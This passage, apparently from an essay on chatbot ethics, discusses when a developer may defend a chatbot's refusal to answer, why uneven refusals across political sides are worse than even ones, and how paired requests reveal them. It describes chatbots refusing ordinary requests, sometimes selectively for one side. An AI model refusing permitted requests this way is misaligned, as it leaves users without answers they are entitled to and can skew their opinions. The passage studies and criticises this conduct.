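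The developer can reply that the result would have been the same if she had never built a chatbot, and that it isn't her job to make up for a shortage of leaflets. This defence is stronger than James's for leaving the food where he found it, because his customers had to walk past some layout, while Omar can look elsewhere. It weakens as people come to depend on chatbots and stop looking elsewhere. It is weakest when someone needs the answer to a factual question, and Fisher and colleagues give the example of members of a minority who want to know their rights.

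Uneven refusals are worse than even ones. If both sides make the same number of requests, a model that declines 5 per cent from each side has the same overall refusal rate as one that declines 10 per cent from one side and none from the other. Anthropic's paired requests can reveal the difference by showing whether a model writes an essay for one side but refuses the matching essay for the other.

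The developer's reason also matters here. If she switches off answers about rent control because the model keeps getting the figures wrong, she can tell users so and send them to the city's official voter guide. If she does it because the answers were winning votes for the side she opposes, she has chosen silence for its effect on users' opinions.
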